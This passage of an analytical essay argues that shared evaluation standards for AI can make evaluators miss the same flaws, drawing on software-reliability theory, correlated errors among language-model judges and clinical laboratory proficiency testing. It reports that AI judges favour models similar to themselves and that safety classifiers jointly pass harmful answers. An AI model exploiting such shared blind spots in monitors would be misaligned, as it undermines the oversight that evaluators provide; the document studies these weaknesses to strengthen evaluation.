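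Pre-registration is a shared process that can protect variety in evaluation, because every evaluator would be bound to a plan but the plans could all differ. Evaluators who pre-register write down their plan before they see the results, which makes it harder to try 20 settings and publish the most convenient one. The network's glossary describes this as best practice in AI evaluation. Yet Reuel and colleagues found no link to a pre-registered plan for any of the 635 benchmarks, though their automated collection may have missed some. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for pre-registration. Two of its ten authors work at the EU's AI Office, so European regulators at least know of the idea.

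### A vote on good practice

Evals-Consensus, a group that wants evaluators to share good practice, has tried to find out what people in the field already agree on. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest*, a newsletter, reported that the group had registered its procedure in advance and wanted participants from government, policy, universities, industry and evaluation.

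AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that, after the Delphi study and a public consultation, Evals-Consensus published guidance on how to construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations. It also reports that individuals and organisations around the world signed a statement in support.

The preregistered Delphi study is much better evidence of agreement than a document that a committee wrote in private. Participants in a Delphi study don't have to contradict a senior colleague face to face, and registering the procedure in advance makes it harder to change the threshold for agreement after the votes are in. The study is weaker evidence that the recommended practices find errors, because the participants judged what evaluators ought to do and didn't test whether evaluators who follow the practices find more errors than those who don't.

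Showing people a summary of the answers can also produce some agreement by itself. A participant who learns that most others rated a practice highly may raise her own rating because they know something she doesn't, or because she doesn't want to disagree with the group. The final ratings look the same in both cases. Comparing answers before and after the summary would help distinguish them, especially if participants had to give reasons for changing their minds.

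An overall vote can also hide a split between groups. If a quarter of the participants came from one group, that whole group could reject a practice that 75% of all participants supported. This would matter most if the objectors were the evaluators who have to do the work or the developers who have to grant access. Contested practices may therefore be more informative for a future standard than accepted ones, because they show where a rule would have to overrule somebody.

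A list of practices that people from government, industry and universities can all accept is best read as the minimum evaluators should do. Few people will vote against documenting a test. A more demanding practice, such as paying a second team to attack the same problem in another way, would cost some of them money and could easily be rejected. Requiring wide agreement therefore tends to favour practices that are cheap or hard to oppose, and to leave out some of the best ways to find errors, which are expensive and easier to oppose.

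### Standards that leave room for different methods

A standard can require different methods as well as shared ones. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three purposes for outside assessments: confirming a developer's result (confirmation), testing the same claim by an independent method (robustness), and adding expertise the developer lacks (supplementation).

Uniform methods are essential for confirming a developer's result, but they would defeat the purpose of testing it by another method and would not help find what the developer had overlooked. Suppose a developer reports that its model completes nine of 20 steps in an attack on an imitation company network. To confirm this, an outsider needs the same network, steps and scoring. If she gets 14, somebody has made a mistake. A second outsider might test the claim differently, by building a network with employees whom the model can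 deceive, and find that the model gets much further. A third might be a specialist in power stations, which the developer never thought to include.

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) makes the same distinction in response to NIST's planned standard on testing and evaluation. A standard could easily include it by requiring every report to state which of the three jobs the evaluator did. Readers would then not mistake three confirmations for three independent tests, and a developer that bought only confirmations would have to disclose that.

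CDT (2025) considers the problem from the perspective of those who commission the work. It accepts that specific tests can motivate action and help hold companies to account, but warns against pursuing them at the expense of broader inquiry. It also wants assessors to disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined. Such disclosure makes reports more alike while leaving assessors free to try something new.

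The AI Evaluator Forum goes further in its letter, calling on developers to embed several evaluation organisations with differing viewpoints and expertise, and to let them publish where they disagree with one another or with the developer's staff. Letting them publish disagreements may matter more than the variety of evaluators. If a developer hires four evaluators and publishes one agreed summary, readers will see little sign of a dispute, even if one of the four found something alarming.

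An audit scheme could combine these ideas by fixing the process and letting auditors choose their tests. It could specify how much confidential information auditors see, how long they have, who pays them and how they record their evidence. Auditors might use this freedom to choose easy tests. New York's auditors had some freedom over their data, and a few used random numbers. The scheme should therefore require auditors to explain publicly why their tests could have revealed the problem they were looking for, and let a rival auditor challenge the explanation.

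Manheim and colleagues (2025) argue that writing more standards can do harm, because the field ends up with many inconsistent standards that few people follow. They propose a permanent board to develop audit methods and keep them up to date. A board could withdraw a test that doesn't work far sooner than a European standards committee. But it would also bring the whole field under one set of experts, so the people who choose its members would have to look for differing views as well as competence.

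### Does a floor become a ceiling?

The best evidence that a minimum standard can become the most that auditors do comes from New York, where the city described its calculations as a minimum and nearly all the audits gave results only for the required categories. Something similar could happen in AI evaluation without any law. Dave and colleagues point out that benchmark scores resemble what economists call a credence good, whose quality buyers cannot judge directly, and evaluations are much the same. If one evaluator charges $40,000 for work that meets the guidance and another charges $70,000 for the same work plus two weeks of open-ended searching, a client who only wants a respectable report will choose the first. The second evaluator must then drop the search or find clients who care about it.

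Guidance can also crowd out other tests when nobody is trying to save money. A small evaluator might have 200 hours per model and spend 80 on standard benchmarks and 120 looking for unexpected dangers. If new rules on trials, human checks and record-keeping add 60 hours to the benchmark work, the benchmark results will be more reliable, but only 60 hours will remain to look for dangers the benchmarks miss. If shared software then saves 50 hours, the evaluator can spend 110 hours on that search. The effect of a minimum standard on the variety of tests therefore depends partly on whether tools that reduce the time needed to meet it arrive with it.

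The International Network's document leaves open what evaluators with few resources should do first, and whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. These may be the document's most important questions for a small evaluator. Without answers, a small evaluator will probably start with the paperwork, because that is what a client or regulator is most likely to check.

The pessimistic view is open to doubt for several reasons. Some auditors in New York did more than the law required, and large developers run many tests that no guidance mentions. A reporting rule can also expose a lazy evaluator, because a report that has to list what was left out makes it easier to see how few tests were run. The current guidance mostly describes how to run and report a test, so it can hardly limit which tests people run except by taking up time and money. In interviews by Groves and colleagues,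 people in the field expressed both views, saying that standards gave them consistency and clarity about the scope of their work but often constrained it in practice.

Evaluators seem most likely to do no more than a minimum standard requires when the buyer wants only proof of compliance, they are short of money, and readers cannot tell a minimal evaluation from a thorough one. All three conditions could hold for many new evaluators if audits become mandatory. They apply less to an established institute with public funding.

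By the end of 2028, reporting should have improved noticeably more than the choice of tests has narrowed. In a sample like the one Reuel and colleagues collected, outside evaluators should give at least half of the basic details needed to repeat a test, up from 16.6%. To check whether evaluators treat the guidance as a limit rather than a minimum, a researcher could take those that published their first report after July 2026 and compare the ones that cite the network's document or the Evals-Consensus guidance with ones of similar size that cite neither. If the guidance acts as a limit, the evaluators that cite it should devote a smaller share of their 2028 tests to the kinds that the network's document leaves out, such as red teaming, tests of agents and studies with human participants. A similar or larger share would mean that the guidance has remained a minimum.

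## How shared methods make misses overlap

Evaluators who share a method, whether because of a law, a rival's example or professional guidance, are more likely to miss the same flaws. In the 1980s, researchers studying computer programs that fail together worked out the probability theory needed to calculate how much a second evaluator then adds.

### Why the second evaluator adds less

Some flaws are harder to find than others. Let θ (the Greek letter theta) be the chance that an evaluator using a certain method misses a particular flaw. It might be 0.05 for a model that explains how to make a poison when asked directly, and 0.8 for a model that does so only after a long conversation in Welsh. If two evaluators use the method separately, each misses the flaw with probability θ, so both miss it with probability θ². Averaging over all flaws, which is what E[ ] stands for, gives

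E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The term E[θ]² is the average miss rate squared, which would be the probability that both evaluators miss a flaw if their misses were independent. Var(θ) is the variance in difficulty between flaws. Because a variance is never negative, two evaluators who share a method are more likely to both miss a flaw than they would be if their misses were independent, unless every flaw is equally hard to find. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) developed this reasoning in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* for programs that different people write separately and that fail on the same input.

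Suppose there are 1,000 flaws, 800 easy to find and 200 hard. Evaluators using the same method miss each easy flaw 5% of the time and each hard flaw 80% of the time. One evaluator then misses 40 easy flaws and 160 hard ones on average, or 20% of the total. Most of these are hard for a second evaluator too. She misses 128 of the 160 hard flaws and two of the 40 easy ones, so the pair overlooks 130 flaws, or 13%. Adding a third evaluator with the same method reduces this only to about 10%. If the second evaluator's misses were independent of the first's, she would miss 20% of the first evaluator's 200 misses, and the pair would overlook 40 flaws, or 4%.

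With two different methods, A and B, the formula becomes

E[θA θB] = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the flaws that are hard to find with A also tend to be hard to find with B, and negative if they tend to be easy. Littlewood and Miller (1989) introduced this version in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. In it, a pair of evaluators using different methods can miss fewer flaws than they would if their misses were independent. Suppose method B is as good as A on average, but its 200 hard flaws are all easy to find with A, and A's 200 hard flaws are all easy to find with B. The pair then misses 4% of the 400 flaws that are hard to find with one of the methods and 0.25% of the other 600, or 1.75% of the total. It would take 11 evaluators using method A to do as well.

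These figures assume that chance partly determines what an evaluator finds each time they use the method. If two evaluators run the same questions through the same software and the model answers similarly, θ is close to 0 or 1 for every flaw, and the second evaluator finds almost nothing new. The figures also assume that θ stays the same over time, but it may change if developers adjust their models to a test they know.

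### Code readers and testers

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the model to finding faults in a single program, which is closer to what AI evaluators do. It used an experiment in which computer science students examined two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. Of the students whose results counted, 27 had learned to look for faults by reading the code and 36 by running the program.

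Some faults were hard for one group and easy for the other. In the second program, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers missed one fault, and 81% of the readers but only 28% of the testers missed another. Littlewood and colleagues calculated from the miss rates that two readers would leave 25.3% of the program's faults undetected, two testers 32.9%, and a reader and a tester 17.9%. If the two groups' misses had been independent, the last figure would have been 21.7%, so the covariance between their miss rates was negative.

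In the first program, the covariance was slightly positive. A reader paired with a tester would miss 19.9% of faults, compared with 19.4% under independence, which is still fewer than two readers (23.5%) or two testers (28.2%) would miss. Eight faults per program are too few to show which result is typical, but they show that two methods can be worth combining even when their hard faults overlap somewhat.

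### When the shared method is still better

A shared method may find more flaws than the methods it replaces. In the worked example, two evaluators who share a method together miss 13% of flaws. Two cruder methods with equal miss rates and independent misses would do better only if each missed less than about 36%. If each missed 30%, together they would miss 9% (30% × 30%), but if each missed 40%, together they would miss 16%. A standard that cuts every evaluator's misses from 40% to 20% can therefore be worth having even though the remaining misses overlap. If the cruder methods' misses also overlap, each would have to miss even fewer flaws to match the standard.

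The benefit of improving a shared method depends on which flaws it helps evaluators find. Suppose one revision lets evaluators find every easy flaw, while another reduces their miss rate on hard flaws from 80% to 60%. Either revision lowers a single evaluator's miss rate from 20% to 16%. But the share of flaws that both evaluators in a pair miss falls from 13% to only 12.8% under the first revision, and to 7.4% under the second. A standards committee that looks only at individual miss rates could not tell the two revisions apart.

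The benefit of variety also depends on how many evaluators must raise an alarm before the regulator acts. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini showed in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that variety can do harm if a majority has to agree. Suppose three methods each find a different third of the flaws. Together they find every flaw if one alarm is enough, but none if two evaluators must agree, whereas three evaluators who all used the same method would still find a third. A regulator that wants to benefit from different methods therefore has to follow up alarms that only one evaluator raises, including more false ones. If two evaluators each wrongly flag 5% of harmless models, and their errors are independent, nearly 10% of harmless models will need a second look.

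### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

People can also make the same mistakes without sharing a method. The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority's answer counts. This should be extremely reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

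In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar echoes justified launching an interceptor. They worked from the same requirements and were told not to discuss the project, but they could choose their own algorithms. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight of the 27 failed.

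Some of the programmers had made the same mistake. Four had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds its numbers. Others had checked for only one of the two angles (0 and 180 degrees) that three points on a straight line can form.

However, programs that shared a mistake did not always fail together. The mistake about cosines made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* adds that many of the joint failures came from faults that seemed unrelated. Descriptions of two evaluation methods may therefore reveal little about whether their misses overlap, so comparing the methods requires looking at what each evaluator missed.

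Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students argued that the experiment was small, that Knight and Leveson had tested the programs too little, and that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had shown this. They said the UCLA studies that supposedly contradicted theirs had not tested for independence. A NASA study of 20 programs, written with a process close to UCLA's, had tested for independence and also rejected it. All these studies used students, but the participant in Knight and Leveson's experiment with more than ten years of professional experience made faults that coincided with those of a student who had none.

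Knight and Leveson argued that UCLA's process left programmers little room to differ. The specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, and the programs had to produce the same intermediate results so that a computer could compare them. UCLA's own report acknowledged that these comparison points restricted the programmers' choices. Standards for AI safety evaluation involve the same trade-off, because requiring results that readers can compare at every step of a test means every evaluator has to use the same steps.

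Combining separate versions still reduced failures a great deal. On average, a single program failed on 0.07% of inputs and a majority vote of three failed on 0.004%, although some trios did worse than some single programs. The programmers worked on the same problem and probably had similar mathematical education, which was enough to make their failures overlap. Evaluators who use different methods probably have overlapping misses too, so the 4% in the worked example is likely optimistic for them.

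### AI models that make the same mistakes

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, and that people have begun experimenting with this again. Evaluators also use language models as judges of other models' answers. Two evaluators with quite different tasks can therefore miss the same flaw if their judges make the same mistakes.

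*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company were more likely to agree when wrong, and so were more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

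Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would predict without having anything unusual in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore also considers how often other models choose the same wrong answer to each question. For someone relying on both models, a shared error has the same result whether or not the models are unusually similar, since neither will detect the other's error.

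Accurate models also agree often just because they are both usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure of the form

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In a simplified version of the similarity measure that counts only right and wrong, two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions by chance. If they match on 91%, they exceed chance by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.09 ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the models' confidence. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

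In the same study, nine models judged other models' answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. The correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the judged models' accuracy. One judge rated a small model from its own family 71% correct and a model from another company 67%, although the small model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%).

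Adding more judges does little to solve this. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. However, the "correct" answer was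 whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the models' shared errors may have been reasonable readings.

Newer models do no better on this measure. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers that already had a trusted verdict. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, about the same as between the two evaluators who share a method in the worked example. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Two independent judges that each err on 8% of cases would both err on 0.64% of them, and 7.7 times that is about 5%. Judges from different companies were no more independent than three Gemini models from Google.

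Hossain and colleagues also used 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset made for safety research, on which all the models found it harder to pick the right answer:

| Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| These three and three Gemini models | 68% | 0.41 | 2.0 | 67.3% |
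| Five small open models | 65% | 0.29 | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| All 11 | 67% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71.3% |

The small models were individually the worst, but adding them to the six leading ones raised the vote's accuracy by four points. This resembles how cruder methods can be worth having because they miss different things. With only 300 pairs, part of the gain could be chance. On the first dataset, where the small models were much further behind (66% accuracy), the three strongest judges voting alone (93.3%) beat the mixed panel of 11 (91.5%).

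It isn't clear why the leading models err together. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each case was for the small models, and the correlation hardly changed on the first dataset. The leading models seem to share their own set of hard cases, perhaps because companies train them on similar material. Whatever the cause, a judge from another company may not give an evaluator an independent check.

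### Scatter and shared bias

Evaluators' results can be wrong because of random scatter, which differs from one run to the next, or because of a bias that they all share. If n evaluators average their results, the expected squared error of the average is

shared bias² + scatter² ÷ n

Adding evaluators reduces scatter in the results but not any bias they share. The main reason to want a common procedure is that it can reduce scatter further by fixing settings such as the number of attempts. But it can also give every evaluator the same bias.

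Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks. Three evaluators with their own set-ups report 45%, 58% and 74%. Embarrassed by the disagreement, they adopt a common scoring program, which fails to count some successful attacks. They then report 41%, 42% and 43%. The gap between the highest and lowest results has fallen from 29 percentage points to 2, but the average has gone from 1 point below the true rate to 18 points below it.

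The old average was accurate partly by luck. If each evaluator's own set-up is typically off by 12 points in a random direction, the average of three is typically off by about seven. A common procedure that removes nearly all the scatter gives a better average if its own bias is smaller than about seven points. Switching to a common procedure sacrifices even less accuracy if the separate set-ups already err in the same direction, for example because no evaluator gives the model enough time.

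*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows how large the shared part of error can be. In the study, small language models made repeated rough estimates of quantities. After the average error on each question in each run was subtracted, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated, so averaging would remove them. But for the typical model, 76–91% of the variation in error came from the question, and repeating the question does not reduce that part. If the models' biases had been independent, averaging across 14 or 15 models would have cut them almost fourfold, but in three of four comparisons it hardly reduced them.

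Evaluators can thus agree closely and still make the same serious mistake. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), three leading models rated the severity of AI agents' harmful actions, and their agreement was 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Yet all three underrated every case in which a later step made an attack worse, because they judged the single worst action instead of the sequence. The error was revealed only by a separate program that worked out the correct rating. Clinical laboratories have a similar problem when a scheme compares them only with others that use the same equipment.

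Similar miss rates do not prove that evaluators miss the same things. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports that three safety classifiers (models that label answers as harmful or harmless) confidently passed 11.2%, 10.9% and 12.4% of 267 harmful answers. If their misses were independent, all three would pass about 0.15% of the answers, probably none of the 267. If their misses overlapped as much as possible, all three would pass the same 29. The reported rates are equally compatible with both cases, so someone has to publish which answers each classifier missed to show how much the misses overlap.

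AI evaluators could measure how much their misses overlap by planting flaws, as the railway researchers did. A developer could train hidden flaws into several models, give the models to two evaluators and record which flaws each one found. If each evaluator missed 20% of 200 planted flaws, about eight joint misses would suggest independence, while 26 would match the shared method in the worked example. Hossain and colleagues recommend something similar for AI judges, using a small set of cases with trusted answers to look for shared mistakes. Evaluators may find planted flaws, which somebody had to think of, more easily than flaws nobody has imagined, so the experiment could make their misses look less alike than they are.

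## Clinical laboratories: shared reference points and shared biases

For decades, clinical laboratories have taken part in proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results. By sharing a reference, laboratories have come to agree much more closely on some measurements, but large groups of them have also agreed on the wrong answer.

### How a laboratory gets its number

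Most instruments measure the amount of a substance in a blood sample indirectly. They compare a signal from the sample, such as the brightness of a chemical reaction, with the signal from a calibrator, a material that contains a stated amount of the substance. Suppose a calibrator labelled 100 units gives a brightness of 50 and a patient's sample gives 60. If brightness rises in proportion to the amount, the instrument reports 120 units. But if the calibrator really contains 110 units, the patient has 132, and every laboratory that uses this calibrator will report results about 9% too low.

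Manufacturers can avoid this by tying their calibrators to a reference method, the most accurate procedure available for measuring a substance. *Experiences and challenges for EQA providers in assessing the commutability* explains that, ideally, nothing else in the blood affects the result. Reference methods are too difficult and expensive for everyday use, so a few specialist laboratories use them to establish the true values of some samples. Manufacturers then adjust their calibrators until their instruments give those values. Ordinary laboratories buy these calibrators, so a manufacturer's mistake affects all its customers at once.

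### Samples that don't behave like blood

Proficiency testing ought to catch such a mistake, but the samples often make this harder. *Important information regarding grading of specimen C-02* (College of American Pathologists, 2003) describes how suppliers make them. They turn donated plasma into serum in large batches, purify it, and add substances back, some of which are not human. Instruments that give similar results on patients' blood may give different results on this material, because the processing affects some methods more than others. These distortions are called matrix effects. A sample without them is commutable, meaning each method gives nearly the result it would give for a patient with the same amount of the substance being measured.

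Matrix effects can be large enough to reverse the ranking of methods. Horowitz and Roberts, in *Proficiency Testing*, describe a vitamin D survey of four groups of laboratories, each using a different method. On one processed sample, the group averages ranged from 51 to 120 nanograms per millilitre. On frozen human serum with very little processing, they ranged from 24 to 30, and the group that had been highest was now lowest. Anyone who relied on the processed sample would have told the wrong laboratories to lower their results.

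This problem was common. In *The accuracy of laboratory measurements in clinical chemistry*, Ross, Miller and colleagues (1998) found matrix effects in 69% of 644 combinations of method group and survey sample. Experts can also disagree about whether a sample is commutable. In *Comparability of thyroid-stimulating hormone immunoassays using fresh frozen human sera*, the same survey material was commutable for three of seven pairs of tests by one recognised criterion and for five by another.

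Organisers usually deal with matrix effects through peer-group grading, which compares each laboratory with the average of those using the same method and assumes that the sample distorts all their results equally. A laboratory that matches its peers is probably operating its instrument correctly, but the comparison doesn't show whether the whole group is right.

### One quantity, many instruments

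Laboratories can produce comparable results by all using the same instrument in the same way. Alternatively, experts can define what laboratories should measure and choose a reference for it, and each laboratory can use any instrument that gives the right answer. The second approach keeps different instruments in use, so comparing their results can still reveal an instrument's errors.

The best-known success of this second approach is the HbA1c blood test. It measures how much of a patient's haemoglobin has sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous eight to 12 weeks. In the early 1990s the result depended heavily on the laboratory. When 111 laboratories using 21 methods measured the same freeze-dried samples, the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the average, was about 25% for a sample with a value of 5.5%. If the results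 followed a bell curve, about one laboratory in six would have reported more than 6.9% and another one in six less than 4.1%. Some of this spread may have come from the freeze-drying.

In 1993, laboratories had not agreed on which form of glycated (sugar-bound) haemoglobin to measure. Only half of those surveyed reported HbA1c or an equivalent, according to Little (2003), in *Glycated Hemoglobin Standardization*. The others reported some other form.

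The same year, researchers completed a nine-year American study, the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial. It showed that patients' risk of complications, such as damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves, was closely related to their HbA1c. Doctors could now set targets for treatment, but the targets were useful only if a patient's laboratory measured HbA1c the same way the trial had.

NGSP's *Background* describes the American standardisation programme that followed. Researchers had already tried giving every laboratory the same calibrator, which worked for some methods but failed for others because of matrix effects. In *Standardization of glycohemoglobin results and reference values* (1995), shared calibrators brought the overall average very close to the trial's, but results from two Abbott instruments still deviated.

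When the programme began in 1996, it therefore let each manufacturer calibrate in its own way, then compared the manufacturer's results on fresh blood with those from the trial's method. The organisers chose that method as an interim reference while researchers looked for a better one. It was still in use for a follow-up study, and its results could be related directly to patients' outcomes. A network of reference laboratories now maintains the link to the trial's method, and a central laboratory checks many of them every month.

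To be certified, a manufacturer must come within 5% of the expected result on at least 36 of 40 samples each year (Genzen and Sacks, 2024). Under NGSP rules, a manufacturer that fails twice must wait a year before trying again. According to Little, 98% of about 2,000 laboratories were reporting HbA1c or an equivalent by the end of 2002, and 97% used a certified method.

Variation continued to fall. *College of American Pathologists (CAP) GH5 Survey Data* (Rohlfing, 2026) gives the CV across all laboratories and methods for each sample since 2010. The CV was 3.9–4.2% in the first survey of 2010, 3.4–3.6% in the first of 2015, 2.7–2.9% in the first of 2020 and 2.5–2.7% in the second of 2026, so most of the improvement since 2010 had come by 2020. For a patient with a true value of 7%, a CV of 4% means that about 95% of laboratories would report between 6.4% and 7.6%, and a CV of 2.6% narrows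 that range to 6.6–7.4%.

Rohlfing coordinates the programme's network and so has an interest in its success, but a European trial also found good results. *Impact of Variation between Assays and Reference Intervals* reports that the trial covered 2,166 laboratories in 17 countries and found low bias overall, though laboratories still varied. The American laboratories' results agreed even though they came from 25 groups of instruments and methods. On the dimensions used earlier for AI evaluation, these laboratories had converged on what to measure and how to scale the result, but not on tools.

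### Wrong together

Peer-group grading hides any error that a whole group shares. To find such errors, an organiser needs commutable samples and a reference method. CAP had both in 2003, when it sent laboratories a serum sample called C-02. The sample was made from donated blood that was frozen within about eight hours, with nothing added. CAP graded each laboratory twice, once against its peers and once against reference methods, and allowed the same margin of error both times. Only the peer grade counted for regulators and accreditation.

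Compared with the reference value, sodium results were outside the margin at 88% of laboratories using one kind of instrument, and at 76% and 48% of those using two others. For albumin, a blood protein, results were outside the margin at 77% of laboratories in one group. These laboratories could do little about this themselves, because the manufacturers often supplied the calibrators and chemicals as well as the instruments. Results for calcium, glucose and potassium were much better, with no group's average more than 10% from the reference value.

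Creatinine, a waste product that doctors use to judge how well the kidneys work, was among the worst. In *Creatinine measurement*, Miller, Myers and colleagues (2005) analysed results from 5,624 laboratories, all of which had acceptable results on all five samples in their survey. Even so, 30 of the 50 peer groups were significantly biased relative to the reference method. The true value was 0.90 milligrams per decilitre, and the group averages ranged from 0.06 too low to 0.31 too high, so the largest error was about a third of the true value.

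A statistically significant bias can be too small to affect a patient, especially when a group has many laboratories. But Horowitz and Roberts report that only nine of the 50 groups were accurate enough for the national programme that wanted to use creatinine to detect early kidney disease. The bias depended mainly on the manufacturer. Miller and colleagues found it in 63% of groups using the older chemical method and 50% of those using enzymes, so switching from one method to the other would not reliably have removed it.

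After removing matrix effects, Ross and colleagues estimated that 48% of the variance between laboratories in the 1994 survey came from such shared errors, specifically calibration errors common to a peer group. Grading laboratories against their peers misses these errors and can detect only those that differed between laboratories, runs or specimens, which accounted for the rest of the variance.

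Shared bias varies between substances, and even between patients. Miller, Myers and colleagues (2008) found in *State of the art in trueness and interlaboratory harmonization for 10 analytes* that more than 87.5% of peer groups met the goal for bias on glucose, iron, potassium and uric acid, but fewer than 52% did on the other six substances. Horowitz and Roberts describe a testosterone survey that included a sample from a woman whose true level was 7.4 nanograms per decilitre. The two peer groups averaged 33.4 and 20.2. On samples from men, who have far more testosterone, about 80% of laboratories came within 14% of the true value. A method that works well for most patients can therefore be badly wrong for some, and all the laboratories that use it will make the same mistake.

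Laboratories whose HbA1c results agree closely can still fail when they are graded against a reference value. In Rohlfing's data, 205 laboratories using Tosoh's G8 analyser averaged 10.18% on a sample with a reference value of 9.71%, with a coefficient of variation of 1.4%. If their results followed a bell curve, practically none would fail a limit of ±6% around the group's average, but about a fifth would fail the same limit around the reference value.

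Laboratories with smaller biases can still pass. On another sample, these laboratories averaged 6.55% when the reference value was 6.34%. Most of them would pass, but doctors commonly diagnose diabetes at 6.5%, so the bias could change a diagnosis.

Reference grading is expensive and suitable blood is scarce, so organisers don't use it everywhere. In *Accuracy-based Surveys carve higher QA profile* (Paxton, 2010), Horowitz suggests that about ten laboratories for each manufacturer's test might be enough to judge it. If the other laboratories match those ten on ordinary samples, they probably share any bias the ten have. Even a small programme can therefore reveal a large shared error, though the manufacturer must then correct it. Anthony Killeen, whom Paxton also interviewed, credited this kind of evidence with prompting work that greatly improved creatinine tests.

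### A vitamin that several tests cannot handle

Proficiency testing can also miss an error that occurs only in certain patients. Biotin, or vitamin B7, is a popular supplement for hair, skin and nails. It binds very strongly to a protein called streptavidin, so manufacturers use the pair to hold together parts of many immunoassays (tests that use antibodies to catch a substance). If a patient's blood contains a lot of biotin, the extra biotin occupies the places where those parts should attach.

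*An Analysis of the Biotin–(Strept)avidin System in Immunoassays* explains that the effect depends on the design of the test. Lost signal makes the result too low in tests where a stronger signal means more of the substance, and too high in tests where a stronger signal means less of it.

Tests for thyroid disease can include both designs. Biotin can make thyroid hormones look high and TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, look low, which is the usual pattern of an overactive thyroid. It can also produce a positive antibody test, so the results resemble Graves' disease, according to *Approach to the Patient With Raised Thyroid Hormones and Nonsuppressed TSH*. A doctor then sees several results that seem to confirm each other because the same error produced them all.

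Repeating the test on the same type of instrument will usually repeat the error. *Spurious Serum Hormone Immunoassay Results* recommends starting with a fresh sample when a result doesn't fit the patient. That would catch a mislabelled tube, but not interference from biotin if the patient is still taking it. Using a different brand of analyser may not help either. *How Biotin Induces Misleading Results in Thyroid Bioassays* describes four cases in which analysers from Roche and Snibe, both of which used biotin chemistry, wrongly indicated an overactive thyroid. One patient's medication was partly changed as a result. The false results disappeared when the patients stopped taking biotin.

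An instrument that doesn't use the biotin link could have revealed the error at once, but such an instrument may be hard to find where one design dominates. In China, about 85% of instruments for one common type of immunoassay rely on biotin chemistry, according to *Development and Evaluation of an Anti-Biotin Interference Method in Biotin-Streptavidin Immunoassays*. Two laboratories there could buy from different manufacturers and still be unlikely to catch each other's error.

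Doctors use troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle, to diagnose heart attacks. In *Biotin and high-sensitivity cardiac troponin T assay*, Schrapp, Fraissinet and colleagues (2018) found that adding biotin to plasma made troponin results from a Roche analyser on average 24% too low at the smallest dose and 98% too low at the largest. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration warned doctors about biotin after reports of harm that included one death. Lab Tests Online's *FDA warns biotin may affect some lab test results* reports that the patient who died had taken high doses of biotin and had a falsely low troponin result.

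Ordinary proficiency testing would probably not have exposed this problem, because a survey sample made from many people's blood is unlikely to contain enough biotin to distort the results. Even if it did, laboratories using the same chemistry would get similar wrong results and pass. To find the error, an organiser would have to suspect biotin, add it to a sample, and compare the results with a method that biotin doesn't affect.

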